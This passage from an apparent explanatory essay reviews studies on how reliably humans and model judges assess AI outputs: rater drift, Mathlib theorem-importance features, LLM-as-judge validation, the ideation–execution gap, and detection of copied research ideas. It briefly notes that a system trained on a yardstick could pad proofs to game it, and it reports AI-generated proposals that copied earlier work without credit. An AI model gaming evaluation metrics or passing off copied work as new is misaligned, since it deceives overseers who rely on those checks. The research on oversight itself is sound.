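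Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and the apparent decline across all 18 averaged 1.40 points a month. The average decline fell to 0.19 points a month when they subtracted, for each model, the monthly changes seen in pairs that did not include that model.

An overseer could use the same method. Suppose people reject 20% of a system's outputs in January and 26% in June, while their rejection rate for an unchanged reference set rises from 18% to 25%. The system's rate rose one percentage point less than the reference set's, so its outputs have probably improved slightly. But Chen and colleagues caution against removing all drift, because people's needs may really have grown. They recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures.

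### Scientists who rate the same idea twice

Experts' ratings can vary even when their standards have not clearly changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know they would see it again.

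Their ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to clearly exceed the measurement error. Averaging four independent ratings would halve that error.

The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment is better evidence of noise than of the drift named in its title. The weights people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

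Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. The new set scored 0.29 points higher, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. After correcting for that rise, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Tuning therefore brought no demonstrable gain, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

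### What mathematicians single out

Stable judgments are of limited use if every judge wants something different. Mathematics offers a way to measure how much judges share, because mathematicians leave records of which results they consider important. Gangloff used three such records for Mathlib, the library of computer-checked mathematics:

- Marked: contributors list the theorem among the main results of its file (3,205 theorems).
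- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: the theorem's documentation gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

The three groups overlap very little, so they are nearly separate tests.

Gangloff described each theorem by features of its statement and proof. These include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to it, the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and how many subfields the proof draws on. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's subfield, and the theorem's score is a weighted sum:

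score = *w*₁ × feature 1 + *w*₂ × feature 2 + …

A statistical model chooses the weights that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest.

The measure of success is again the share of pairs in which a singled-out theorem scores higher than another theorem from the same subfield, so guessing would give 0.5.

The same test can be applied to the program that invents properties of the integers from 1 to 100. Suppose people single out "is even", "is prime" and "is perfect", but not "equals itself", "is divisible by 4" or "is 37". Pairing each property they chose with each one they didn't gives nine pairs. The rule that rewards a large share of examples ranks four pairs correctly and four wrongly, and ties on "is prime" and "is divisible by 4". Counting the tie as half, it scores 4.5/9, or 0.50. The rarity rule reverses every ranking and also scores 0.50. Changing the rule changed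 the program's own scores greatly, but neither rule matches people's choices better than guessing.

Gangloff's features did much better.

| Basis for the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Use of the theorem in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Language-model judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
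| All features known before any later use | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Those features plus the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Adding later use to the other features made almost no difference. As soon as a theorem has a proof, a system could therefore estimate how much mathematicians would value it.

The features compare less well with the judge than the table suggests, because they include information about the proof. When the judge also had the proof, it roughly matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of which results people teach and survey.

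A score of 0.783 is also less impressive when good results are rare, and only about 1.4% of the theorems are marked. If roughly 22% of the others outscore a typical marked theorem, about 50,000 unmarked theorems rank above it, which is too many for anyone to read.

### How much of the judgment is shared

Gangloff then fitted one set of weights to all three records together and measured how much each record lost by using the shared weights instead of its own:

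share kept = (result with shared weights − 0.5) / (result with own weights − 0.5)

This is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for marked theorems, 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour long proofs of short statements, deep chains of earlier results, and proofs that draw on several subfields.

The features did not detect distinct tastes in subfields such as algebra and probability. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse or no better. Individual authors, however, had small but stable preferences about which results to put in their introductions.

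Part of the pattern carried over to other communities. On a list of 100 theorems in Metamath, a separate library, weights learned from Mathlib scored 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights learned from Metamath itself. But the Mathlib weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on Metamath results not named after a person. Many of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law.

### A yardstick for a machine's taste

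Researchers can use these records to test any system that scores theorems. They can run the system's scoring function on Mathlib and count how often it ranks a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one. The result does not depend on how highly the system rates its own output, and researchers can repeat the test whenever the system revises its criterion.

The measure stops being an outside check if developers train the system on it. For example, a system that learned to favour long proofs of short statements could pad its proofs.

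It is also weaker for new concepts, which programs such as AM and EvoAbstract invent. When Gangloff tried to predict which definitions Mathlib's contributors list as main ones, the features available at the start scored only 0.609 and the judge scored 0.549, while later use scored 0.677. A definition's value seems to depend on how people later use it, so a system could reasonably disagree with people at first.

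The study is also limited by its records, which come mainly from pure mathematics, and by its use of a weighted sum, which cannot represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. The features also did not reliably distinguish a real theorem from dull variants of it. Without clues from the surrounding text, they identified the real one in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

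The records also show what people valued in the past, and people may change their values for good reason. A low score on the yardstick is therefore a reason to look more closely at a system's criterion, but it does not prove that the criterion is wrong.

### How often researchers check model judges

Few fields have records like Mathlib's, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on language generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Language models extracted details from the papers, and people checked samples of the results.

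Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge. In 2025, 46% did, overtaking the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a model judge with people, which is about a third of those that used one. Across all six years, 254 of the 679 papers with a model judge made this comparison.

A lack of human data only partly explains this. Of the papers that used both kinds of evaluation, 179 did not compare them, although about three-quarters of those 179 had measured at least one criterion both ways.

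Across 70 manually reviewed papers, model judges agreed moderately well with humans on overall quality. On narrower criteria such as fluency and coherence, the typical correlation was about 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely. Rubrics rely on narrow criteria like these, and model judges also fell well short in RubricBench when they used their own rubrics.

### Research ideas before and after testing

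New research ideas may be the hardest outputs to judge, because their value depends on work that nobody has done yet. In an earlier Stanford University study, experts rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happened when people carried those ideas out.

In one study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea. 24 of them worked on ideas generated by AI and 19 on ideas from humans. Reviewers then scored the finished projects out of 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

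| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the projects were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with slightly higher scores, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Scores before and after the work were only weakly related, which is more relevant to oversight because it concerns how well experts can judge an idea on paper.

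The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is surprising, because running an experiment cannot make an idea less new. The finished projects may have revealed similarities to earlier work that were hard to see in the written proposals. Stricter reviewers alone cannot explain the fall, because the human ideas kept their novelty scores.

### Experts' preferences and disagreements

Experts may also favour ideas like their own. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked authors of recent papers to rate AI ideas generated from the problems those papers addressed. The 6,749 scientists who replied were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even after the researchers accounted for the scientists' ratings of each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability. Probability counted more than twice as much as novelty.

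A system that sets unusual goals could therefore get low ratings partly because its goals are unfamiliar. But the preference may be partly reasonable, since the people who wrote the hypotheses presumably had evidence for them.

Bao and colleagues prompted models to rate the ideas, and the models' ratings had correlations of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A model that they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 69% of pairs, it chose the idea that a biologist had rated more novel. For comparison, they calculated that two peer reviewers agree 61% of the time on which of two conference submissions is better. The two figures come from different tasks, so they do not show that the model judges better than people. The trained model also reflects current taste and would reproduce any prejudice in the ratings.

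*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports a test in which two experts and two model judges chose the less obvious of two research questions, one based on a real paper and one generated by a model. The experts agreed with each other 54% of the time and the models agreed with each other 62% of the time, but experts and models agreed only 30–40% of the time.

One expert chose the question from the real paper in 62% of cases and the other in 56%. If there were no ties, two people choosing independently at those rates would agree about 51% of the time, so the experts' 54% agreement is weak evidence of a shared standard. The models tended to prefer the generated questions, so agreement between them is not evidence of human approval.

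### Finding the source of a copied idea

Experts can judge more reliably whether someone has already published an idea, because others can check any source they find. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained copied work and to look for the originals.

The experts found that 12 of 50 documents, or 24%, had copied a method or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed these cases. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36%. The confirmed cases included two of the four sample proposals that the Stanford team had published.

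The instructions probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier novelty ratings, because the earlier reviewers had no reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi did not have experts search human-written proposals in the same way, so the study does not show whether AI systems copy more than people do. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated AI plans in some fields an average of 4 out of 5 for novelty, but the study did not directly search for copied work.

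Automatic checks often miss disguised copies. The Stanford system's built-in check removed only about 1% of proposals. AI models are also unstable judges of novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that small changes to their instructions caused large swings in accuracy, especially on AI-generated ideas.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, propose checking each claim in a proposal separately for novelty. Their system, ClaimNov, extracts the claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers and rates how fully the earlier work covers each one. A language model then decides whether the whole proposal is new and, if not, names the source.

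Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on 380 disguised versions of published papers and on 400 AI ideas that researchers later developed in part. It rejected 97% of the disguised papers and only 1.5% of the later-developed ideas. Other checks that caught many copies also tended to reject many good ideas. Checking claims separately also helped with mixed proposals. When they added one published contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov kept 91, compared with 76 for the best existing check.

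The test of disguised papers was easier than a real search, because the original was always among at most 20 candidates. In practice, a system or an expert would first have to find it in the whole literature.
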